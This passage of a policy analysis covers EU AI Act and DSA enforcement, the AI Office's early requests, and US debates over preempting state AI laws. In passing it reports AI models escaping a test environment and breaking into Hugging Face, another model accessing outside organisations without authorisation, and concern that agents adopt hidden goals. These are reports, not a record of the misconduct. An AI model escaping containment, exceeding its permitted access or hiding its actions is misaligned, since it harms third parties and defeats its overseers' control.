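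Sweden won an action against the Commission under Article 265 TFEU in 2015, after the Commission missed a December 2013 deadline in EU legislation to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals. Article 59 of the DSA sets a comparable deadline, giving the Commission two months to assess a referred case. Article 265 is therefore most useful for smaller services, though a successful action would produce only an assessment and perhaps another letter to the Irish regulator.

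The Grok case falls in between. Because the Commission has opened proceedings, it must eventually either find that X broke the rules or formally close the investigation. A claimant could argue that the Commission was taking unreasonably long to do so. That argument would almost certainly fail after ten months, since the first X decision took two years. It would be respectable after three or four years, given that children are among the victims and the Commission already has most of the evidence.

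The teacher could not realistically bring the action. A private claimant must show that the Commission failed to adopt a decision addressed to her, or one that would have concerned her directly and individually. The DSA gives her a right to complain to her national coordinator but no right to a decision from the Commission. A member state or the European Parliament does not have to prove a personal interest, so France would be a much better claimant.

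France might get more from the formal letter than from the lawsuit, since Sweden waited about a year and a half for its judgment. The Parliament tried this kind of pressure in 2021, when it sued the Commission for not using a new power to withhold EU money from governments that undermine the rule of law. The Commission used the power against Hungary in April 2022, and the Parliament dropped its case. The lawsuit may not have influenced that decision much, because the Commission had been waiting for the Court of Justice to confirm that the power was lawful.

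## Who steps in under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission acts first and alone on general-purpose AI models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. National authorities act first on high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the Commission settles disagreements between them. The options when a regulator does nothing therefore depend on whether the problem lies in the model or in a product built with it.

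### Models start in Brussels

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission must entrust the work to its AI Office. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Every provider must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

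The AI Office can demand documents and run its own tests on a model. The Commission can ask the provider to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes these powers.

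### What the Digital Omnibus moved and postponed

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave the AI Office exclusive competence over chatbots like the Dublin company's. The Office could already supervise these systems, but not exclusively. The Omnibus also made it responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities kept several areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts, policing, much of finance and regulated products such as medical devices.

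The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over these systems. The Office can inspect a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. The maximum fine for a banned practice, such as the Dublin chatbot digitally undressing real people, is 7 percent of annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher.

A limit on sharing evidence could slow the AI Office down. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officials may use information gathered under the DSA to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, and the same applies in reverse. The AI Office may therefore have to ask X again for evidence about Grok that the Commission's platform team already holds. Zenner and Koomen report that the two teams have struggled to coordinate on deepfakes.

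The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Until December 2027, national authorities can enforce little beyond the bans and the transparency rules, such as the duty to label deepfakes.

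### Who can push the AI Office to act

Several groups can bring a problem to the AI Office, but few can make it do anything.

| Who | What they can do | What the AI Office must do |
|---|---|---|
| A company that builds on a model | Complain about the model's provider (Article 89) | Nothing specific |
| The scientific panel | Send a "qualified alert" about a model (Article 90) | Inform the AI Board of any measures it takes |
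| A national authority that cannot get information about a model | Ask for the information (Article 75(3)) | Supply what it considers relevant within 30 days |
| A national authority that suspects a system under the AI Office's supervision | Ask for an assessment (Article 75(2a)) | Say within four months whether it will use its powers, with reasons if not |
| A national authority concerned about a model | Ask the Commission to use its powers (Article 88(2)) | Nothing specific |
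| Anyone | Complain about an AI system (Article 85) | Take the complaint into account |

Only a national authority's request for information obliges the AI Office to do more than listen or reply. The authority can make this request only when it is investigating a high-risk system and has made every appropriate effort to get the information itself. The AI Office decides what information is relevant and does not have to open a case against the model's provider. Because the high-risk rules have been postponed, authorities will have little use for this power before December 2027.

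A qualified alert carries more weight than an ordinary complaint. The Commission chooses the panel's experts, but they must be independent of AI providers and may not take instructions from anyone. They can send a qualified alert when they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. After informing the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to. Article 90 sets no deadline for a response and does not require the Commission to publish the alert.

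The panel is still new, having first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No alert from the panel appears to have become public.

If the French authority asks about the Dublin company's chatbot on 15 December 2026, the AI Office has four months to answer, until 15 April 2027. It has no deadline for answering questions about the model the chatbot runs on, even though the fault may lie in the model.

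### How one country's ban can spread

For systems that national authorities supervise, Articles 79 to 81 set out a *safeguard procedure*. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states.

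Authorities in other member states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and they must restrict the system in their own markets. If any of them objects, the Commission must settle the dispute within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice, and its decision binds every member state.

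Suppose a small company sells an undressing app built on another developer's model, which puts national authorities in charge. On 11 January 2027, the French authority finds that the app breaks the ban and gives the company until 1 February to fix it. The company does nothing, and France bans the app on 1 February. If no one objected, the other countries would have to follow in early March. If a country objected, the Commission would have to decide by early April.

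The AI Act's procedure is far faster than the GDPR's ordinary one. An emergency order under the GDPR lapses unless other authorities support it, whereas a ban under the AI Act extends across the EU unless somebody objects. The authority in the company's home country has no special role, so any regulator willing to act can start the process alone.

The procedure also covers a company that avoids the high-risk rules by classifying its product as low-risk. Under Article 80, an authority that doubts the classification must check it. It can then order the company to comply and, if the company refuses, start the same sequence of national measures and objections. A company that misclassified its product to escape the rules faces a fine.

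But the Commission reviews only measures that national authorities have taken. If none of them acts, the safeguard procedure gives the Commission no power to start a measure itself. The procedure also does not apply to the systems that the AI Office supervises, so the French authority could not use it against the Dublin chatbot.

### Countries that have not named an authority

Each member state had to name at least one market surveillance authority and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). No later count appears to be public, so the total for late 2026 is uncertain. The March figure may understate progress, because a government can name authorities before it notifies the Commission of a contact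 point.

The AI Act provides no substitute for a missing national authority. The AI Office does not take over its work, and an authority in another country can act only on its own market. If France's ban on the undressing app became binding everywhere, a country without an authority would have nobody to enforce it. That country might also be unable to use the four-month procedure, because requests to the AI Office go through the contact point. The Commission can take the government to court, but its cases over missing DSA coordinators show how slow that is.

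The Omnibus has made these gaps less harmful, because the AI Office supervises a company that runs a chatbot on its own model even in a country that has set up no authority of its own.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office faced its first serious test before it had any powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

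The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned safety, and others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly those sent to companies that had skipped earlier voluntary talks.

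The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the new rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request. Under Article 91, which covers models, a provider has no such option and risks a fine if it does not answer.

On 11 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic about a model that had accessed three outside organisations without authorisation. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

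On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has announced no fine, recall or other binding measure against a model provider.

Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission's DSA cases have generally taken longer to reach preliminary findings, and the AI Office began asking questions within weeks. Bot Mutiny notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents at all. OpenAI's agents were under evaluation, and the Act generally excludes testing done before a model reaches the market. However, Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that stem from development as well as use. The AI Office would have to establish which models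 were involved and whether they were already on the EU market.

### If the AI Office had opened nothing

Suppose the AI Office had read OpenAI's blog post and done nothing. Others could still have taken some steps:

- A national authority could have asked the Commission to use its powers over the model. If the incident had involved a product such as ChatGPT, it could also have asked the AI Office to assess that product and expected an answer within four months.
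- The same authority could have acted against another company's product built on the model, but only if that product itself broke the Act.
- The scientific panel could have sent an alert, or asked the Commission to demand information from OpenAI on its behalf.
- The AI Board could have issued an opinion on its own initiative, which would not have bound anyone.
- Companies that build on OpenAI's models could have complained, and OpenAI's staff could have used the AI Office's whistleblower tool.
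- Prosecutors could have investigated the break-in under national criminal law, and data protection authorities could have acted if it exposed personal data.
- A member state or the European Parliament could have sued the Commission for failure to act, though the word "may" in the AI Act would have been as much of an obstacle as it is in the DSA.

None of them could have used the AI Act to make OpenAI change, restrict or withdraw the model. Under their own powers, prosecutors can act only if there is a crime, and data protection authorities only if personal data is involved. If a model behaved dangerously in a test and harmed nobody outside the company, they would probably have no case, and only the AI Office could intervene.

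### One expert supervisor or a single point of failure

The best argument for a single supervisor is that very few people can test a frontier model. Zenner and Koomen say that most member states lack the expertise to supervise the AI Act, and 27 governments competing for the same specialists would probably each end up with too few. The model is the same in every member state, so separate national investigations would repeat the work and could produce conflicting orders. A single supervisor also rules out forum shopping between countries.

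The argument is weaker if the office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites outside experts to advise on how to evaluate systemic-risk models. The amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the EU's budget negotiators still decide how much it gets.

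As under the DSA, the larger problem is independence, which the AI Act requires of national authorities but not of the Commission. Zenner and Koomen report that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search that competition officials had already prepared. If something similar happened to a case against an AI developer, no other body could take it over.

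Zenner and Koomen propose an enforcement agency that would also have powers over model providers. They would build it from an existing EU executive agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. Model providers would still have only one supervisor, and the new agency could also be slow or short of staff.

The shortage of expertise is a good reason for the AI Office to act first, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else. Some breaches can be proven without testing a model. For example, a national authority could establish from letters and dates that a provider reported an incident late or never wrote the required documentation. The EU could let national authorities enforce those duties if the AI Office has not acted within a fixed period, while the AI Office remains responsible for evaluating models.

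A smaller reform would extend the four-month deadline to alerts from the scientific panel and to national requests about models. The AI Office could still decline to act, but it would have to give reasons.

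## What federal preemption of state AI laws removes

American states can still make and enforce their own AI rules, a freedom that Europe's national authorities have largely lost over frontier developers. Since 2025, the Trump administration and members of both parties in Congress have tried to restrict this freedom through preemption. The effect on fallback enforcement depends on whether preemption displaces the states' rules, their power to enforce, or both.

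### Express, conflict and field preemption

*Express preemption* means that Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption when Congress has written nothing about it. They find *conflict preemption* when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. They find *field preemption* when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, even ones consistent with the federal rules. For example, a state may not set its own safety standards for nuclear reactors, though it may refuse a new nuclear plant because it would cost too much.

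Congress has passed very little AI law that could conflict with state rules or leave no room for them, so the arguments since 2025 have mostly been about clauses in bills that would expressly preempt state law.

A federal preemption clause can set a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place, or a ceiling, which overrides them. Most recent proposals set ceilings on some subjects and leave others to the states, so much of the dispute is about which subjects the ceiling covers.

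### Losing the rule and losing the power to enforce it

Federal preemption can remove a state's AI rules without removing its enforcement power. Congress can bar Ohio from writing its own rule and still let Ohio's attorney general sue companies that break the federal rule. Congress can also leave a state's rule in place but stop the state from enforcing it.

A federal banking regulator has tried to displace both state laws and states' power to enforce them. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, barred states from applying many of their mortgage lending laws to those banks. It also claimed the sole right to enforce the state laws that still applied, including laws against racial discrimination in lending. When New York's attorney general asked several banks about their lending in 2005, the Comptroller's office and a banking association sued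 to stop him. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), decided after the mortgage market had collapsed, the Supreme Court held that New York could go to court to enforce its own fair-lending law but could not demand the banks' records on its own authority.

If a federal AI law is a ceiling, meaning states cannot set stricter rules, and only a federal agency can enforce it, nobody else can enforce that law when the agency does not act. If state attorneys general can enforce it too, they can compensate when the agency fails to bring cases, but not when it fails to write adequate rules. Suppose Congress tells the Commerce Department to set minimum standards for developers' safety plans, and the department sets standards that almost any plan would meet. An attorney general could sue only the few companies that fell below them. If the federal law were a floor instead, the state could write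 a stricter standard and enforce that.

General laws would usually survive a federal ceiling. Ohio could still use its consumer protection law for the nurse, because a product on sale has harmed an identifiable person. The law would be much less useful against a developer that skipped a safety test but hadn't yet harmed anyone.

### The moratorium and the executive order

Congress's first attempt to preempt state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, while sparing laws that make AI easier to use. A compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.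 Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". There would often have been no first-line regulator to act on AI harms.

In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order to try to achieve some of the effects of preemption without Congress. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to deny those states part of the money left in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it received the money.

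An executive order cannot itself preempt a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that has contested every federal preemption move since the order, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right about the president, but an agency can preempt state law if Congress has authorized it to. No statute clearly gives any agency that authority over AI in general.

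The grant condition shows how a state can keep its rule but lose enforcement. A company that broke the rule would still be acting illegally, but the state would have promised not to act. People in that state might not notice the difference until they complained.

### What happened in Colorado

The order singled out Colorado, where a 2024 law required companies that develop or use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

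Neither argument depended on a federal AI law. If they had succeeded, Colorado would have lost its rule and no federal rule would have replaced it.

Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before the court ruled on those arguments. Bullock describes the replacement, SB 189, as less onerous and more business-friendly. The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but it was not the only cause. The governor had asked for amendments when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it. The case is therefore weak evidence that the task force can defeat state laws in court, and somewhat better evidence that a state under pressure may weaken a law rather than spend years defending it.

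### The preemption clauses of 2026

After the moratorium failed, supporters of preemption began to offer federal safety rules in exchange for it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). House members, senators and Anthropic have since offered other versions.

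| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, for three years | General laws, common-law claims, rules on deployment and use |
| FRONTIER Act, July | New duties on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, the state's own use of AI |
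| Senate talks, September | State AI laws, with no text published | Not known |
| Anthropic's bill, October | Some state laws, in wording the company promised to rewrite | Not settled |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November summary | Not clear without the bill's text | Stricter state laws |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | Not clear without the bill's text | Stronger state protections |

The June draft and the July bill would both displace state rules but let state attorneys general enforce the federal ones.

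### How much counts as "development"

The June draft would clearly have displaced the state laws most similar to it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting by frontier developers. The draft would have turned much of their content into federal law.

The draft would also have displaced some rules without setting binding ones in their place. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), these included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. They also included part of another California law, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The federal standards agency would have written voluntary standards to replace the watermarking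 requirement. A watermark could help the nurse show that a picture of her is fake, but an attorney general cannot sue a company for ignoring a voluntary standard.

Bullock doubts that a court would read the draft as reaching only the three frontier safety laws, as some commentators did. No existing preemption law uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so he compares it with phrases that courts have already interpreted. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law with a connection to AI. But it is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email, which covers only state laws whose text names the forbidden subject. He expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice.

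In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down, as applied to slaughterhouses, California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding to the rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban in effect regulated how they operate. A state law on chatbots could be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

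Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law and a Texas law that bans developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes. State laws protecting children from chatbots might or might not have survived. Under the draft, Ohio could have punished someone who used a chatbot to undress the nurse in a photograph, but it probably could not have copied the Texas ban on building AI for that purpose.

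### What the July bill narrowed and what it left open

Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) limits the ceiling on state law to three subjects connected with catastrophic risk: developers' disclosures about it, outside audits, and reports of safety incidents. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion of damage in one incident. The nurse's case falls well outside this definition, so Ohio could still copy the Texas ban.

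According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The wording of the July bill leaves several gaps.

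Federal preemption protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to developers above certain thresholds. For example, the annual audit applies only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A state could not require a catastrophic-risk audit from a developer that had spent $900 million, even though the federal audit duty would not apply to it either. The Commerce Department could widen this gap by raising the thresholds, but it could not lower them.

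**The first year.** The ceiling would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal safety plan and arrange their first audit. During that time, a developer might have to follow neither California's rules on safety plans nor the federal ones.

The July bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft but has no expiry date. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, which would have forced Congress to look at it again. Under the July bill, if the federal rules became outdated, states would have to wait for Congress to change the law.

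The bill forbids only "new substantive obligations", and the meaning of "new" is unclear. California could argue that its 2025 law is not new. Companies would cite the official *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), which lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. A state would have a better argument if it copied the federal duties exactly and added its own penalties, because companies would have no new duty to meet. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about medical devices and allowed state claims for damages where the state's requirements matched the federal ones. A state that won this argument would keep its own enforcement power even under a ceiling.

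### From a ceiling towards a floor

The Senate talks pointed towards broad federal preemption. Majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a duty on developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The bill would also have let the government block some unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report.

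In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. The episode shows that a frontier developer can support federal safety rules and still want to limit what states may add to them.

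After the midterm elections, House proposals moved toward letting states keep stricter AI laws. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve such laws, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). The same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

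Courts will apply the wording of the bills, not these descriptions. A clause that saves "stricter" state laws can lead to disputes about which law is stricter. If a state requires a brief incident report within three days and Congress requires a detailed one within 15 days, a company could argue that the state's rule is different rather than stricter.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) had recorded no further action by September. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, published on 7 December, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard.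 Democrats may be more likely to insist on a floor, but Trahan's June draft was a ceiling, and President Trump would have to sign any bill they passed.

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of a ceiling argue that a company should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The December 2025 order also criticized the patchwork and said it is hardest on start-ups.

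If Ohio and Texas enforce the same federal rule, a company has one set of duties whichever state sues it. The company might still face several investigations at once, and two courts could interpret the rule differently, but Congress can reduce those problems without banning state enforcement.

The frontier safety laws are currently a weak example of the patchwork of state AI laws because they are largely alike. Their penalties differ, and Illinois and New York require companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours while California allows 15 days, but a frontier developer can meet all three deadlines by using the shortest. The argument about compliance costs is stronger for California's training-data law, which applies to start-ups as well as large companies. But the July bill would leave that law mostly intact, so it would do little for the companies that the patchwork probably burdens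 most.

Obernolte and Trahan also argue that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines" (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Developers will rarely build a separate model for each state, so California's rules can shape what people in Ohio use, although Ohioans did not vote for those rules. Courts are unlikely to solve this problem for Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) that effects on farmers elsewhere were not, by themselves, enough to strike down a California law on pork.

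The best argument for federal rules rests on national security and expertise. Bullock points out that the federal government has far more money, staff and experience with complicated regulation than any state. California's law lets xAI comply with a minimal safety plan. Illinois requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the auditors, whom the developers pay. A federal regulator could set minimum standards for both safety plans and audits.

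Bullock also describes how, without a federal AI law, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A statute would at least give the company a procedure and the government clear powers. But the need for a competent federal regulator is not a reason to stop states from acting when that regulator fails to. Bullock supports the federal framework but opposes the June draft's broad preemption.

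### The case for keeping state laws

In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. They objected that it would remove state protections against known harms without replacing them with a federal scheme, which would have left the attorneys general with no state or federal rule to enforce.

Safety groups made a different argument about the June draft, which did contain federal rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the draft would turn a floor set by the states into a federal ceiling, and he described state lawmakers as a backstop. His concern was mainly about rules, and an attorney general cannot replace a legislature that has lost the power to respond to a new risk.

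Bullock thinks losing future state laws matters more than losing existing ones. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, and they would probably pass stronger ones as the risks become clearer. A federal ceiling could therefore leave the rules as they were in 2026 while the models keep improving.

Trahan's office answered part of this objection by describing its draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Having multiple enforcers is a good safeguard if federal prosecutors do nothing, but it does not help if the Commerce Department writes weak rules. Bullock notes that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

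Congress could reduce this risk without giving up a national standard. It could let each state rule stand until the matching federal duty applies, and restore the states' power if the Commerce Department misses a deadline to write or update its rules. The June draft's three-year limit would also have returned power to the states, but on a fixed date, whether or not the federal regulator had acted.

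## State attorneys general as second enforcers of a federal AI standard

If Congress replaced state AI rules with a federal standard, state attorneys general could still help enforce it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* argues that with several enforcers behind one standard, the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

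That document describes the June 2026 draft. July's FRONTIER Act also lets states sue, but the Justice Department can halt a state's case by filing its own.

### Two older models

Trahan's office cites the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) as a model. COPPA restricts the data companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The FTC writes the detailed rules, and any state attorney general can sue in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. The attorney general normally has to notify the FTC first, and the FTC may join the case. While an FTC case is pending, no state may start another against the same defendant under the same rule.

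States have used their power to enforce the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) against large companies. In 2019, New York and the FTC obtained $170 million from Google over children's data on YouTube, with $34 million going to New York. In 2023, 33 states sued Meta under COPPA and their own consumer laws.

Section 1042 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act lets state attorneys general enforce the Act's ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance, with limits for national banks. They must notify the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which may join the case, but the section does not bar a state from suing while the Bureau's own case is pending.

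The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the student loan company Navient in January 2017, and Pennsylvania sued it that October. Navient argued that the federal case blocked the state's, but in *Pennsylvania v. Navient* (2020), a federal appeals court held that both could proceed. Navient settled with 39 attorneys general in January 2022, mostly by cancelling $1.7 billion of debt. The Bureau's case ended in September 2024 with a $120 million settlement.

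The states finished more than two years earlier and got more. They also had claims under their own laws, so their result was not due to section 1042 alone.

### What the FRONTIER Act would let a state enforce

The bill text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published in July lets states help enforce two groups of duties. Section 4, on transparency, requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of whether they did. It also requires frontier developers to report serious incidents. Section 5, on verification, applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough.

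The maximum penalty under either section is $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. A court can also order the developer to comply.

A state could sue a developer that ignored its own safety plan, because section 4 makes following the plan a legal duty. Section 5 requires a developer to tell the outside verifier how it will respond to recommended fixes, but no clause requires it to carry them out. A state could therefore sue over withheld records or a false report, but probably not over safeguards that the verifier had found inadequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, only the commerce secretary could order a halt, and only the US Attorney General could sue to enforce the order.

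A state must opt in before it can sue under these sections, a step that COPPA and Dodd-Frank do not require. States opt in "pursuant to" regulations from the Commerce Department, but the bill only permits the department to write those regulations and sets no deadline. If the department never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. If that argument succeeded, the federal regulator's inaction would prevent states from suing, even though state suits are supposed to make up for such inaction. A court might well reject the argument and accept a letter from the attorney general, but the bill should settle the point.

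The verification duties have the same weakness. They begin a year after the department licenses the first verifier that can take on a client, and the bill doesn't say when it must do so. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for verifiers to take years to build. Until that market exists, states would have nothing to enforce under section 5.

States would also receive less information than federal officials. Trahan's office said that under the June draft, attorneys general could opt in to receive all the non-public information. Under the July bill, they could receive confidential incident reports, but developers would send them redacted copies of audits and verifiers' assessments. Only the Commerce and Justice Departments would have an express right to the unredacted assessments. A state that thinks a developer has redacted too much of an assessment could ask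 the Commerce Department to review it, and the department would have 30 days to decide.

One clause does help a state when the federal government does not act. It lets a verifier refer a violation of section 5 directly to every state that has opted in, so a state could learn of the violation without waiting for federal officials to report it.

### When a federal case displaces a state case

The FRONTIER Act's rules on notice, federal intervention and new state suits closely follow COPPA's, but its rule on state cases already under way appears in neither older law.

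| | COPPA | Dodd-Frank, section 1042 | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| State must opt in | No | No | Yes |
| State must notify federal officials before suing | Yes, if feasible | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, if feasible |
| Federal officials may join the state's case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State may sue while a federal case is pending | Not the same defendant under the same rule | Yes | Not the same defendant over the same violations |
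| Effect of a new federal case on an earlier state case | None specified | None specified | The court must pause the overlapping claims |

The transparency and verification sections contain almost the same text. Under the transparency section, a state must notify the Commerce Department as well as the Justice Department. Neither section imposes a waiting period, so a state could send the notice and file its case on the same day.

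The transparency section also seems to have a drafting mistake. Its bar on new state suits refers to a federal case brought under the paragraph that authorises state cases. The verification section has the correct cross-reference, and a judge would probably interpret both sections the same way.

A large developer that operates a frontier model without registering faces a penalty of $10,000 a day, which states can also sue to collect. The rules on notice and pausing do not cover these suits, but this would rarely matter, since a company worth suing is likely to have registered.

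It is unclear whether the November revisions change any of this. If the final text preserves stricter state laws, as Trahan's summary said it would, the pause would matter much less, because it covers only suits under the federal Act. California could still sue under its own law, whatever the Justice Department did.

Congress may also add duties for states to enforce. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the bill, sought to add language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. States could enforce a containment duty placed in section 4, but not one that only the commerce secretary could impose by emergency order.

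### Ohio sues and the Justice Department settles

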